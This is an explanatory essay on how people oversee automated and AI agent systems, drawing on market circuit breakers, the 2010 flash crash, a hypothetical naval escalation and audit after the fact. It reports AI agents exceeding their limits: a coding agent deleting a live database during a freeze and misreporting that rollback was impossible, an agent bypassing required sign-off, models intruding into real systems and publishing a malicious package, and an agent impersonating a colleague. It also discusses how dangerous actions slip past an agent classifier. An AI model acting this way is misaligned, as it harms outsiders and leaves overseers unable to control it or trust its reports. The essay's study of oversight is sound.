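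The interruptions show that many users were still paying attention, but most interruptions had little to do with harm. Anthropic had its AI model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help to continue alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the data do not show how many.

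They also don't give a catch rate, the share of harmful turns that users interrupt. Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns. Interrupting that many at random would catch about 9% of the harmful ones, and nobody has shown how much better than that experienced users do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also gives the increase less weight, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have needed less correction, people may have been watching less closely, or both.

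Other studies suggest that users who no longer have to answer prompts often turn to something else. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Eight participants in the first Magentic-UI experiment wanted to leave the agent running and come back later. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, several software practitioners said they skipped the reasoning that agents display because it took too long to read or there was too much of it. One said that following it closely turned a user who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". These habits are sensible when an assistant can't do much damage in a few minutes, but they turn a monitoring design into something close to an audit design, even though the settings stay the same.

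A visible failure may make people more vigilant, but a single success afterward may undo most of that effect. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at it, because people who delegate a task lose practice in the skills they need to judge it. Much of the research cited in their position paper concerns AI use in general rather than supervision. Their proposals include rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses at important moments. The Singapore Consensus cites a related finding from Anthropic, about its Claude Mythos Preview model, that greater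 autonomy makes casual oversight harder and tempts users to provide less of it.

The case for monitoring is stronger when the monitor has some indication of where to look. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats overseeing many agents as a problem of rationing attention, and calls for explicit criteria for when an agent must pause and ask. According to Anthropic, Claude Code already stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Each pause works like an approval step, since the agent waits for an answer. But the agent decides when to pause, so the pauses don't protect against errors it doesn't recognise.

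People can also decide beforehand when to interrupt. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers anticipate an agent's failures and configure it to prevent particular mistakes. If the software cannot sink a boat, the person monitoring it has one less thing to watch for, but such limits only cover dangers that somebody foresaw.

Saved attention therefore helps most with slow, conspicuous errors that a person can stop without first working out the cause. It does not help with a nine-second deletion, since even an officer who notices at once needs another 70 seconds in the strait example. An organisation could find out which kind of monitoring it has by planting a fault in a test and timing each of the five steps. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, time, the quality of the intervention and the recovery, instead of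 only checking that a control exists.

If the drill shows that people are too slow, the organisation can lengthen the window for the acts it most needs to stop. The officer's slowest response took 110 seconds, so a two-minute timeout before each ramming would let the officer stop every one, while jamming and other reversible acts went ahead at full speed. Justified rammings would have to wait too.

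## Automatic halts that return the decision to people

A circuit breaker halts the machine only when activity crosses a preset threshold. Until then the machine runs at full speed, which it could not do with a timeout before each ramming. The trigger is automatic, so nobody has to notice or diagnose a problem first. The halt is meant to give people time to decide what happens next.

Suppose the officer's software halts its own boats once an exchange has climbed three rungs. Two machines that climb a rung every two seconds reach that point in six seconds, while an officer needs 90 seconds to press a button. If the rival stops too, the officer can then spend 40 seconds understanding the situation and 20 deciding what to do without further escalation.

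How the halt ends also matters. If the boats stay idle until the officer agrees to restart them, the breaker turns a monitoring design into an approval design. If they restart automatically after a set time, the exchange continues unless the officer intervenes. Stock markets mostly use timed halts and have the longest record of how people behave around them.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes, an event known as the flash crash. The official account is a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's timeline and adds an analysis of the trading records. The trade publication FOW covered the report in detail in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

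The crash began in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and unfilled orders to buy E-minis had fallen from about $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. A mutual fund then set out to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

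| Time (p.m.) | What happened in E-mini futures |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have built up, the program sells faster, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
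| 2:45:28 | With only $58 million of buying orders left, the exchange's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and begins to rise |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to its level before the fall |

The fund's program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within seconds, bought some of the contracts and then passed them rapidly among themselves. Every resale counted as volume, so for each 1,000 contracts they exchanged, the program was due to sell another 90. Buyers were disappearing that afternoon despite the high volume, which would normally suggest there were plenty. The same fund manager had earlier made a sale of similar or larger size using both human traders and software, and it had taken five hours.

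At Knight Capital, one firm's software repeated the same error. The flash crash was closer to escalation because several programs responded to one another, and each fall in price made further selling more likely.

The pause came from an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-minis trade, and no person chose to start or end it. Many traders leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, so one sale can set off the next. As the CFTC explained at a hearing that May, the exchange's software pauses trading when it detects that waiting stop orders could cause such a cascade. New orders can then arrive and restore the balance between buyers and sellers.

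Five seconds gives people very little time to think. The regulators concluded that a pause lets traders reassess their strategies and lets algorithms reset their parameters. The effect on algorithms seems more likely here, although traders who had watched prices fall for several minutes may have needed only a moment to act. The pause did not make the sellers reconsider, and the recovery came from buyers. The fund's program continued for more than five minutes after the pause, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that the large sellers were still selling heavily as prices began to rise.

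Kirilenko and colleagues also suggest why a pause might bring buyers back. The fastest traders often take the last contracts available at one price just before the price moves, which makes it costlier for slower traders to stay in the market, including those who would otherwise steady it. During a pause, nobody gains by being first. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by an auction, so that orders collect and are then matched all at once.

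The pause plausibly helped, since the price had fallen 1.7% in the 15 seconds before it and steadied straight afterwards. But nobody can know what would have happened without it, and a 5% fall would have attracted some bargain hunters anyway. A much longer pause in August 2015 had no such striking result. According to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces an SEC research note, E-minis hit a 5% limit before the stock market opened and stopped trading from 9:25 to 9:30. The largest fund tracking the S&P 500 still opened 5.2% down, and prices were unusually volatile around the opening.

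### Why individual shares kept falling

CME's pause covered only its own futures, and shares trade on other exchanges. At about 2:45, just as futures prices were starting to recover, a second crisis began in individual shares.

The violent price moves triggered many trading firms' own automatic pauses. Staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. They considered whether the prices were a data error, how much they stood to lose, and whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades, leaving them with unwanted positions. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Some firms resumed trading on more cautious terms, and others stopped bidding altogether. A few switched to trading by hand but could handle only a small number of securities that way.

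Each firm's breaker returned the decision to people as intended, but together the breakers made the market worse. The paused firms stopped buying while everyone else's sell orders kept arriving, many of them stop orders from small investors. Dealers who normally filled such orders themselves sent them to the exchanges instead, adding to the selling there when few buyers remained.

Some shares sold for a penny because the only bids left were placeholders that dealers never expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges cancelled those trades after the close. But more than 98% of the shares traded in those twenty minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 prices.

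The United States already had a circuit breaker for the whole stock market, but it did not trip. It required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, according to Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020). The Dow tracks 30 large companies, so it can stay above the threshold while hundreds of smaller securities collapse. Euromoney's *FX comment* quotes SEC chair Mary Schapiro as saying that "disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges" had worsened the disruption.

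### Today's thresholds

Within five weeks, regulators and exchanges had introduced a five-minute halt for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% in five minutes. They have since replaced it with a more graduated rule, and in 2013 they tightened the market-wide thresholds, which the SEC had listed as falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow. The main rules now look like this, with times in US Eastern Time:

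| Rule | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, levels 1 and 2 | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous close, before 3:25 p.m. | All US stock trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |
| Single share, daytime | Best price on offer stays at the edge of a price band for 15 seconds | Trading in that share stops for five minutes |
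| Single share, 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. | An order would trade more than about 20% away from recent prices | The trade cannot take place, but no automatic pause follows |
| S&P 500 futures, outside US hours | Price moves more than 3.5% within an hour | Trading in the futures stops for two minutes |

The market-wide and daytime figures come from *Stock market circuit breakers*, a US government guide for investors, and the futures rule comes from CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The overnight bands are due to begin on 6 December 2026 under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). Overnight, the exchange that lists a share may also halt it at its own discretion, for instance if orders keep arriving outside the bands, so people make this decision at the hours when the fewest of them are watching. The share then stays shut until the night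 session ends.

The daytime rule for single shares, known as "limit up-limit down", first restricts the price of a share and can then pause trading in it. If a large company's shares have averaged $25 over the past five minutes, they can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. When the lowest price any seller will accept falls to $23.75, a 15-second countdown starts. If somebody buys at that price or the seller withdraws the offer in that time, trading continues. Otherwise, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

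In 2025 the countdown started 97,195 times and led to 10,763 pauses, about 43 per trading day, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). The other 89% of cases ended within 15 seconds without a pause. The committee, whose members represent the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, saw no need to adjust the bands. Its counts show that a short block on extreme actions can deal with most disturbances without a full halt, but not how many of the pauses prevented harm.

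A pause in trading also lets people change their minds. When CME's rule against very fast price moves stops a contract, customers can still enter, change or cancel orders, according to CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic*. A halted machine in the strait would need the same feature. If the software resumed by carrying out the orders it had queued before the halt, the officer could not use the extra minute to change them.

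### Four halts in March 2020

The market-wide circuit breaker, introduced in 1988, tripped only once before 2020. It then tripped four times in ten days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. Researchers have drawn different conclusions from those four halts.

The favourable evidence comes from a World Federation of Exchanges study, announced in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. The federation's researchers compared market conditions before and after each halt, using shares just inside and just outside the S&P 500. After trading resumed, returns were steadier, selling pressure had eased, and prices reflected information better. Traders had also held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, with no sign of a rush to sell.

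The federation represents the exchanges that operate circuit breakers, so its method deserves a close look. Halts are designed to begin at one of the worst moments of the day, and conditions often improve after such moments without intervention. A before-and-after comparison will therefore tend to make halts look more effective than they are.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses difference-in-differences, a method meant to reduce this problem. It subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that experienced the event. By this measure, the halts made prices more volatile immediately after reopening and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. They also increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen furthest. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market despite the initial disruption.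 However, a market-wide halt stops trading in all US shares, so the comparison group has to come from other times or places, and few of those resemble March 2020.

The two results may be compatible, since a turbulent reopening can be followed by a calmer hour. The second study also found that exchanges reopened at noticeably different times, which might explain some of the early turbulence. If buyers did return for the worst-hit shares, the halts worked much as the 2010 pause appears to have.

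Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, doubts that the halts were necessary. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports his view that the market showed "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as it neared the threshold. Prices may have been falling because the news was bad, and a breaker that measures only the size of a fall halts trading whether the selling is panic or a sensible response. In the strait, a real attack and a software fault could push the exchange up the same three rungs, and the breaker would halt the officer's boats in both cases.

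Evidence on halts in single shares is also unsettled. Moise (2023) found that single-share breakers interfered with trading during the COVID-19 crisis and fragmented the market. A source at a European exchange told Fortune that these breakers had worked well, whereas market-wide suspensions risked adding to uncertainty. The federation's study partly supports this view, because the firms that normally stand ready to trade were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a single-share one.

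### How an approaching halt can speed up selling

China's experience was much worse. From January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. According to *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, the index hit the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the market closed for the day at 1:33. On 7 January the first halt came at 9:42 a.m. and the market closed for the day at 9:58, about a minute after reopening, so investors could trade for only roughly 13 minutes. The authorities suspended the rule from the next day.

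The thresholds were part of the problem because they were too close together. The first two American levels were six percentage points apart. After the first halt in this case, a further fall of only two points would close the market, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to do it immediately.

Something similar had happened in New York on 27 October 1997, the only American halt before 2020. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) recounts that a 350-point fall in the Dow triggered a 30-minute halt at 2:36 p.m. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the Dow's loss reached the next threshold of 550 points, and the market closed early. On all three days, the halt gave people time to think, and many apparently decided to sell.

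As prices approach the threshold for a trading halt, people hurry to sell before trading stops, and their selling makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect, and it means a rule meant to prevent a crash can hasten one.

Chen and colleagues show how this could happen even if nobody panics. Their model has two investors, an optimist and a pessimist, who disagree about how much a share will eventually pay. The optimist normally borrows money to buy more shares and adjusts the holding as news arrives. If the price S falls to a threshold, the market closes until the end of the period:

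S ≤ (1 − α) × S₀

Here S₀ is the opening price and α is the permitted fall, so α = 0.07 gives a 7% breaker. The effect then follows in four steps:

1. Once the market closes, the optimist can no longer sell shares to repay the loan if bad news arrives. To avoid any risk of ruin, the optimist must hold no borrowed shares at the moment of closure.
2. The pessimist has to be willing to hold the shares that the optimist gives up, so the closing price must drop to what the pessimist thinks they are worth.
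3. The optimist foresees this and starts selling as the threshold comes near.
4. Those sales lower the price and make it more volatile, so it reaches the threshold more often than it would in a market with no breaker.

Volatility increases more when the pessimist has less of the wealth. As an illustration, suppose the optimist values a share at $100 and the pessimist at $80. In an open market, the price is roughly an average of the two, weighted by wealth. If the pessimist has half the wealth, the price is about $90 and drops $10 to $80 at closure. If the pessimist has a tenth, it is about $98 and drops $18. A halt can therefore be most disruptive in a market where nearly everyone was confident.

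The model also implies that records from before a breaker existed will understate how often it will trip, because people behave differently once it exists. A designer who relies on those records may set the threshold too tight. Designers of military software would have the same problem if they chose a threshold from logs of past encounters and commanders on either side knew about the rule.

Chen and colleagues describe their model as an account of the drawbacks of circuit breakers. It leaves out the benefits that other theories predict, such as time for information to spread. In its basic version, the market also stays closed until the end of the period after a halt, which resembles the Chinese closures more than a 15-minute pause. Even in this model, the breaker helps in one way, by making very large daily price swings less common.

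The model's predictions broadly match E-mini trading between 2013 and 2020. Vereckey reports that as the market approached a threshold, prices became more volatile, more people traded, and the risk shifted towards sharp falls. But markets that have fallen a long way are usually volatile, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the threshold caused these changes.

Jian and colleagues used second-by-second records of index futures to compare trading under the breaker with a period without it in which the index also moved far enough to have triggered a halt. Sudden price jumps became more likely as the index neared the threshold, but only when the rule was in force. Ordinary volatility and the chance of a further fall did not change. Demand for immediate trades increased, but the supply of waiting orders did not. This is better evidence of a magnet effect, although the rule lasted only four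 trading days and investors may have been unusually nervous because it was new.

Laboratory markets remove some of these complications. *An experimental study of circuit breakers* ran nine of them under three rules: a closure, a temporary halt and no interruption. The rules made no difference to how far prices strayed from the asset's true value, or to traders' profits. Both depended more on whether some participants knew things that others did not. But mandatory closures led people to trade earlier. With only nine markets, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on prices.

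The evidence for a magnet effect is therefore strongest where a halt is long or final and the threshold is tight. The effect could also appear in a conflict. If both sides in the strait knew that every boat would freeze after the third ramming, each would want its boats in the best positions before then and might ram sooner to get them there. A brief halt would give them less reason to hurry than one lasting until morning.

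### Three blocks in a row

Anthropic's Claude Code now has a similar circuit breaker for AI agents. Its auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session. As with limit up-limit down, a single attempt outside the limits is refused, and the wider halt comes only if the problem persists. Unlike a trading pause, this halt lasts until a person responds.

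The rule should rarely trigger by accident. If the classifier blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, as Anthropic's earlier test found, a session would need about 5,000 ordinary actions to produce twenty mistaken blocks. Three mistaken blocks in a row would be extremely unlikely if the mistakes were independent, but often they won't be, because an agent that tries a legitimate task in three similar ways may be blocked for the same mistaken reason each time.

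The rule can also trip too late. If an agent kept attempting dangerous actions and the classifier caught each with its measured probability of 89%, it would catch all of the first three about 70% of the time. In the other 30% of cases, at least one would get through before the user heard anything. The counter registers only the actions the classifier catches, so a deletion that gets through does not change the count.

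The person may not do any better than the classifier. If the fallback replaces the classifier's judgement with that of a user like Anthropic's testers, the next dangerous action has an 86% chance of approval, even though the agent has just made three suspicious attempts. Designers can avoid this by keeping the classifier's veto and also requiring the person's approval.

The user may also be more alert than the testers were, because three blocks are a visible sign of trouble. The programmers described earlier found more hidden defects immediately after a visible failure. Anthropic has not published catch rates for approvals that follow a fallback. Planting a dangerous command just after the third block would measure them directly. The prompt would probably work better if it listed what the classifier had refused and why.

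### Halting only one side

An exchange can stop every buyer and seller at once because all their trades pass through its computers. When trading is spread across many venues, a regulator can set rules for all of them. The SEC's overnight order, for example, requires every venue open then to prevent trades outside the same bands. Rival states have no shared computer that must process their moves and no regulator above them, so the officer's breaker in the strait stops only the officer's own boats.

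A halt on one side, like an approval step, is enough only if the rival's software waits for a reply. A rival that learned the threshold could trigger the halt deliberately and then attack boats that weren't allowed to respond.

The private pauses of trading firms in 2010 seem to be the closest parallel to a fleet halting on its own, since each firm could stop only itself. Those pauses worsened the market's fall by removing buyers who might have slowed it. A one-sided halt by a fleet could instead calm a conflict, because it removes one of the two parties driving the escalation. The exception is a fleet whose readiness to respond was deterring an attack.

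Markets also have a source of calm that conflicts lack, because a low enough price attracts buyers who expect to profit. The pause of 2010 and the halts of 2020 both seem to have helped by giving these buyers time to arrive. No one has a similar profit motive to step between two fleets after a ramming, and during a pause commanders can bring up more boats while leaders telephone each other. Evidence that halts restore order in markets is therefore weak evidence that they would do so in a war.

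A breaker also needs a measurement that everyone accepts. The S&P 500 has a single published value, whereas two navies would rely on their own sensors and could disagree about whether a collision was a ramming or an accident. They would also have to agree on what counts as a rung. A stock exchange can let prices fall 7% before it halts trading because prices can recover. In the strait, the third rung may be a sinking, so a useful breaker would have to trip before the first irreversible act. A threshold that low would halt many encounters that were never going to become dangerous.

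States could still install circuit breakers on their own systems and tell each other the thresholds. The Pentagon already has a rule of this kind, which limits the time and area of a weapon's engagements, though it applies only to American weapons. If two programs each moved only in reply to the other, either side's halt would stop both without a common authority. But each state would have to trust that the other's software contained the rule and that nobody would switch it off in a crisis. Traders don't need that trust because an exchange's halt binds them whether or not they agree to it.

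## Audit after the act, and what can still be undone

If no breaker trips and no monitor presses stop in time, the next person who can intervene is whoever reads the log. An audit cannot slow the episode it reviews. In the ladder model, two unapproved machines reach the top in 20 seconds, however soon afterward someone reads the log. An auditor can still undo some of the effects, change how the machine behaves in the next episode, or deter people who know a review is coming.

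A periodic review can still stop an escalation that lasts longer than the gap between reviews. The two booksellers' programs took weeks to push a textbook past $23 million, and someone who checked the price daily could have stopped the climb after a single rise of 27%. But checking that often is slow monitoring rather than an audit after the act.

### Four degrees of reversibility

How much an auditor can undo depends on the act:

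| Degree | In the strait | In software |
|---|---|---|
| Undone at no cost | The software changes a patrol route, but no boat has moved yet | An agent moves a file to the recycle bin |
| Undone at a cost | Boats sail to the wrong channel and have to come back | An agent deletes a database that has a recent backup |
| Compensated but not undone | The software sinks an uncrewed boat, and its owner accepts payment | Customers lose a day's use of a service and get a refund |
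| Irreversible | A collision kills somebody on a passing fishing boat | Outsiders read a secret |

One act can have effects in several rows of the table. The officer can stop jamming without losing anything, but a boat that missed an order while its link was down may have drifted into a position with serious consequences.

How easily an act can be undone varies with its circumstances. Wang and colleagues, who compiled the 695 agent incidents, argue that what people can undo depends on how an organisation deploys an agent, not only on the underlying model. The same deletion belongs in the second row of the table if a separate backup exists and in the third or fourth if it doesn't. Acts also tend to move down the table over time, becoming harder to undo as other people build on them.

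In an exchange, the rival's replies also make escalation harder to undo. An officer who reverses the first step in the morning leaves in place the rival's answer to it and everything that followed. By the time the exchange reaches the top of the ladder, the rival has acted ten times, and the officer cannot undo any of those acts.

### Cancelling trades after the flash crash

The exchanges undid many automated trades after the flash crash of 2010. *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010) describes the common rule their officials worked out as the markets closed that day. They would cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price 60% or more away from the last trade at or before 2:40. They could do this because the trades were entries in their own records, and US share trades then took three business days to settle, so the shares and money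 had generally not changed hands.

Suppose a share traded at $40 just before 2:40, collapsed, and was back at $40 by the close. An investor whose stop order sold the share for $15 got it back because the trade was cancelled. Another investor who sold for $17 lost $23, because a price only 57.5% below $40 was not low enough for the trade to be cancelled.

The rule could also turn a trader's profit into a loss. A trader who bought a share at $15 and sold it at $30 during the recovery made $15. Once the exchanges cancelled the purchase but let the sale stand, the trader owed a share that now cost $40, for a loss of $10.

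Most of the people who sold cheaply got nothing back. In *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* (2010), Schapiro cited an estimate that the fall had triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders in half an hour. If each order had been filled at 10% below the closing price, those investors would have lost over $200 million. Schapiro called 10% very conservative, which is debatable because more than 98% of the shares traded in the worst twenty minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 prices. However, stop orders may have been concentrated in the shares that fell furthest.

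A year later, Marketplace (2011) asked Schapiro about listeners whose stop orders had sold their shares automatically and left them with huge tax bills. Schapiro acknowledged that many sales at unreasonably low prices had stood. *The Flash Crash: An Examination of Shareholder Wealth and Market Quality* found that even stocks with cancelled trades had an average return 1.77% below what a benchmark would predict over the two days starting with the crash. The study also suggests that the extreme trades could have helped prices reflect information sooner. Some of that shortfall may therefore have been justified, so it is not a clean measure of what the cancellations failed to repair.

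An auditor who looked only at closing prices could have missed the episode. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), about 70% of the securities with cancelled trades were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of assets and trade like shares. Yet the companies that run these funds told the SEC that they had seen no significant internal problems. They valued their holdings at closing prices, and the market had recovered by the close.

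Schapiro also testified that human involvement would probably have prevented the trades at absurd prices. A person asked to approve the sale of a $40 share for a penny can easily refuse, but the officials who met after the close had a much harder decision, because any cutoff they chose for canceling trades would leave some bad trades standing and take away some honest profits.

### A deleted database and thirteen hours offline

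In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live production database during a freeze on changes. Wang and colleagues recount that the founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete, and that the agent reported it had acted "without permission".

The founder, Jason Lemkin, said afterwards that the agent had ruled out a rollback, but that the rollback worked. The deletion therefore belongs in the second row of the table, although anyone who believed the agent would have put it lower. An auditor should test whether an act can be undone before accepting the agent's answer, particularly if the agent has just broken an instruction.

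The same year, Amazon assigned its Kiro agent to fix a bug. The agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off that Amazon required for changes to live systems. It took a service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offline in mainland China for roughly thirteen hours. Nobody approved the change, so people could only respond to its effects.

Restoring a service fixes the fault but doesn't reverse the losses from the thirteen-hour outage. A customer who missed a deadline during that time can at best receive compensation. Wang and colleagues point out that the people cut off had never dealt with the agent, so they had no veto and no reason to prepare for its mistakes.

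### Months before anyone noticed

Some failures can go unnoticed for much longer than those two, which were obvious once they had happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations during tests, with the earliest incidents in April. The company identified all three on 24 July, the day after it began reviewing its records, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything.

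Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth incident, from January. The first search missed it, and the company found it only in August, at least six months after it happened. The test runs in the four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Someone watching live would therefore have had hours to step in, far longer than the officer in the strait gets, but the company discovered the incident only through a later audit.

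Within a single incident, people could repair some kinds of damage more fully than others. One model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. The removal protected anyone who had not yet installed the package, but 15 real systems had already run it, and one of them leaked its owner's credentials. The owner can replace those credentials but cannot take back any information an intruder has already read with them. Another model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The deleted records can be restored if somebody kept a copy, but the owner of the downloaded data has to trust whoever holds it to erase it.

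In July, Anthropic was still working with the two organisations on repairs. Delay makes this harder, because each month adds legitimate changes that simply restoring an old backup would erase.

### Why restoring the machine is not enough

The usual way to undo a software error is to return the system to a saved state. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that this works less well for an agent that acts on the world, because restoring the agent's own state leaves its outside effects in place. The software around the agent often keeps no record of which effects have already occurred.

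Suppose an agent pays an invoice and then makes an error, so its operator restores the agent to a point before the payment. The agent no longer has any record of paying, and it pays again. Ordinary payment systems prevent this by attaching a unique key to each request, so that the recipient ignores a repeat. But an agent writes its request anew each time, perhaps in different wording or form, so the second request's key may not match the first.

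They also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent from a saved state would have ended the waiting, but the chat system would still have listed a false Alex Turner.

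An AI model annotated 95 failed agent runs for the study. According to its annotations, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 runs, and in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. The exact split depends on one model's reading of the logs, and it reported only medium confidence in most of its records. The agents were answering questions and writing software, which left few outside effects to repair, so agents with more power to act might fare worse.

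Restoring the software could be dangerous in the strait. If the officer returns it to its state before it rammed a boat, it loses its record of the ramming. When the rival's boats arrive in force, the software treats their response as an unprovoked first move and responds accordingly. To avoid this, the officer would have to restore the software's settings while keeping its record of what both sides had done.

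### Changing the next episode

An audit can do more good by preventing a repeat, as when regulators introduced trading halts for single shares within weeks of the flash crash. How many repeats it prevents depends partly on how quickly it is done. If a fault recurs f times a day and the review takes d days to find and fix it, about f × d repeats happen before the fix. If there is one faulty encounter an hour and an officer reads the log every twelve hours, up to twelve can happen between readings.

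Reviewers also have to find the right fault, which is harder when the result arrives long after the decisions that led to it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, tested this with a naval game. Each player commanded five aircraft for up to seven minutes and decided once a minute how many would attack the enemy carrier and how many would defend their own. One AI adviser recommended how many should attack, and another recommended how many should defend. Each player played six scored games and saw the final score at the end of each.

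The timing of the defence affected scores most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending them immediately and all together. After a bad game, players often left their defence as it was and delayed their attack instead, which had less effect on scores. After heavy losses, those who did change their overall strategy tended to become more cautious, although a bolder defence worked better. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of the system.

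The results are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. The analysis included only 26 players, and Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from what players did next without analysing their explanations. Attack and defence drew on the same five aircraft, so a player who held back attackers may have correctly decided that the defence was too weak but chosen a poor remedy. The "best" strategy was only the one that scored highest in these games.

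The experiment also cannot show that delay caused the mistakes, because no group received immediate feedback on each decision. The screen showed running scores during play, so the feedback was only partly delayed. A better test would give half the players a breakdown of the losses from each decision immediately after they made it.

An auditor has advantages these players lacked, including a full log and time to read it. But people with full logs can still disagree about where things went wrong. In 88 of the runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, human labellers had already marked the decisive mistake. In 37 of those, the AI annotator traced the trouble to an earlier step. The labellers and the annotator were answering slightly different questions, so the labellers were not necessarily wrong, but an auditor who repairs only the later step may leave the original fault in place.

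A simple text search produced firmer evidence, showing that a content filter had shut down the program coordinating one team of agents in 26 of its 58 runs. In those runs, the surrounding software then issued an answer that no agent had written. Human labelers mostly blamed an agent other than the coordinator. That agent may have erred before the shutdown, but retraining it alone would not stop the false answers.

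In the strait, the sinking is the most visible entry in the morning log, so the officer might respond by tightening the rule for sinking boats. If the fault was a rule that required jamming in response to every stray boat, the next night will begin the same way. An auditor could replay the log with one rule changed at a time to see which change stops the escalation, but would have to guess how the rival would have responded.

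### Deterring people who expect a review

People who expect an audit may behave better beforehand. In the simplest account, a person breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. If a commander gains 10 by loosening the software's rules and the penalty is 50, a 10% chance of discovery makes the expected penalty only 5, which is too small to deter. A 30% chance raises it to 15, which should be enough if the commander thinks during the crisis about a review a month away.

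Review after the act can deter the people who configure an AI system and decide how much access it gets, but not the system itself, which has no career to lose. Retraining the system on the auditor's findings may change how it behaves in the next episode, but that isn't deterrence. Nobody appears to have measured whether the prospect of an audit makes people deploy AI agents more carefully.

Penalties matter most where the harm falls on outsiders. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through its own error and settled for $12 million, so it had ample reason to avoid such errors even without a regulator. The Chinese customers of AWS bore much of the harm from an error they had no part in, and in such cases the prospect of a penalty could add to the incentive to prevent errors.

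Later review can also deter people whose actions would help. During the flash crash, some trading firms whose buying might have steadied prices hesitated because the exchanges could later cancel their trades. The firms could not know which trades would be cancelled, because officials agreed on the 60% rule only after the close. The CFTC and SEC staff called for more consistent and predictable cancellation procedures, and by September the exchanges had proposed more objective rules.

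### Approval at the last reversible step

If an audit can repair reversible acts, people might reserve their approval for irreversible ones. The machine would act freely until its next act could not be undone, then stop for a person to approve it. This is attractive because reviewers have limited attention and earlier mistakes do little lasting harm. Wang and colleagues describe a related scheme from the non-profit Partnership on AI, which matches real-time failure detection to the stakes and reversibility of an agent's actions.

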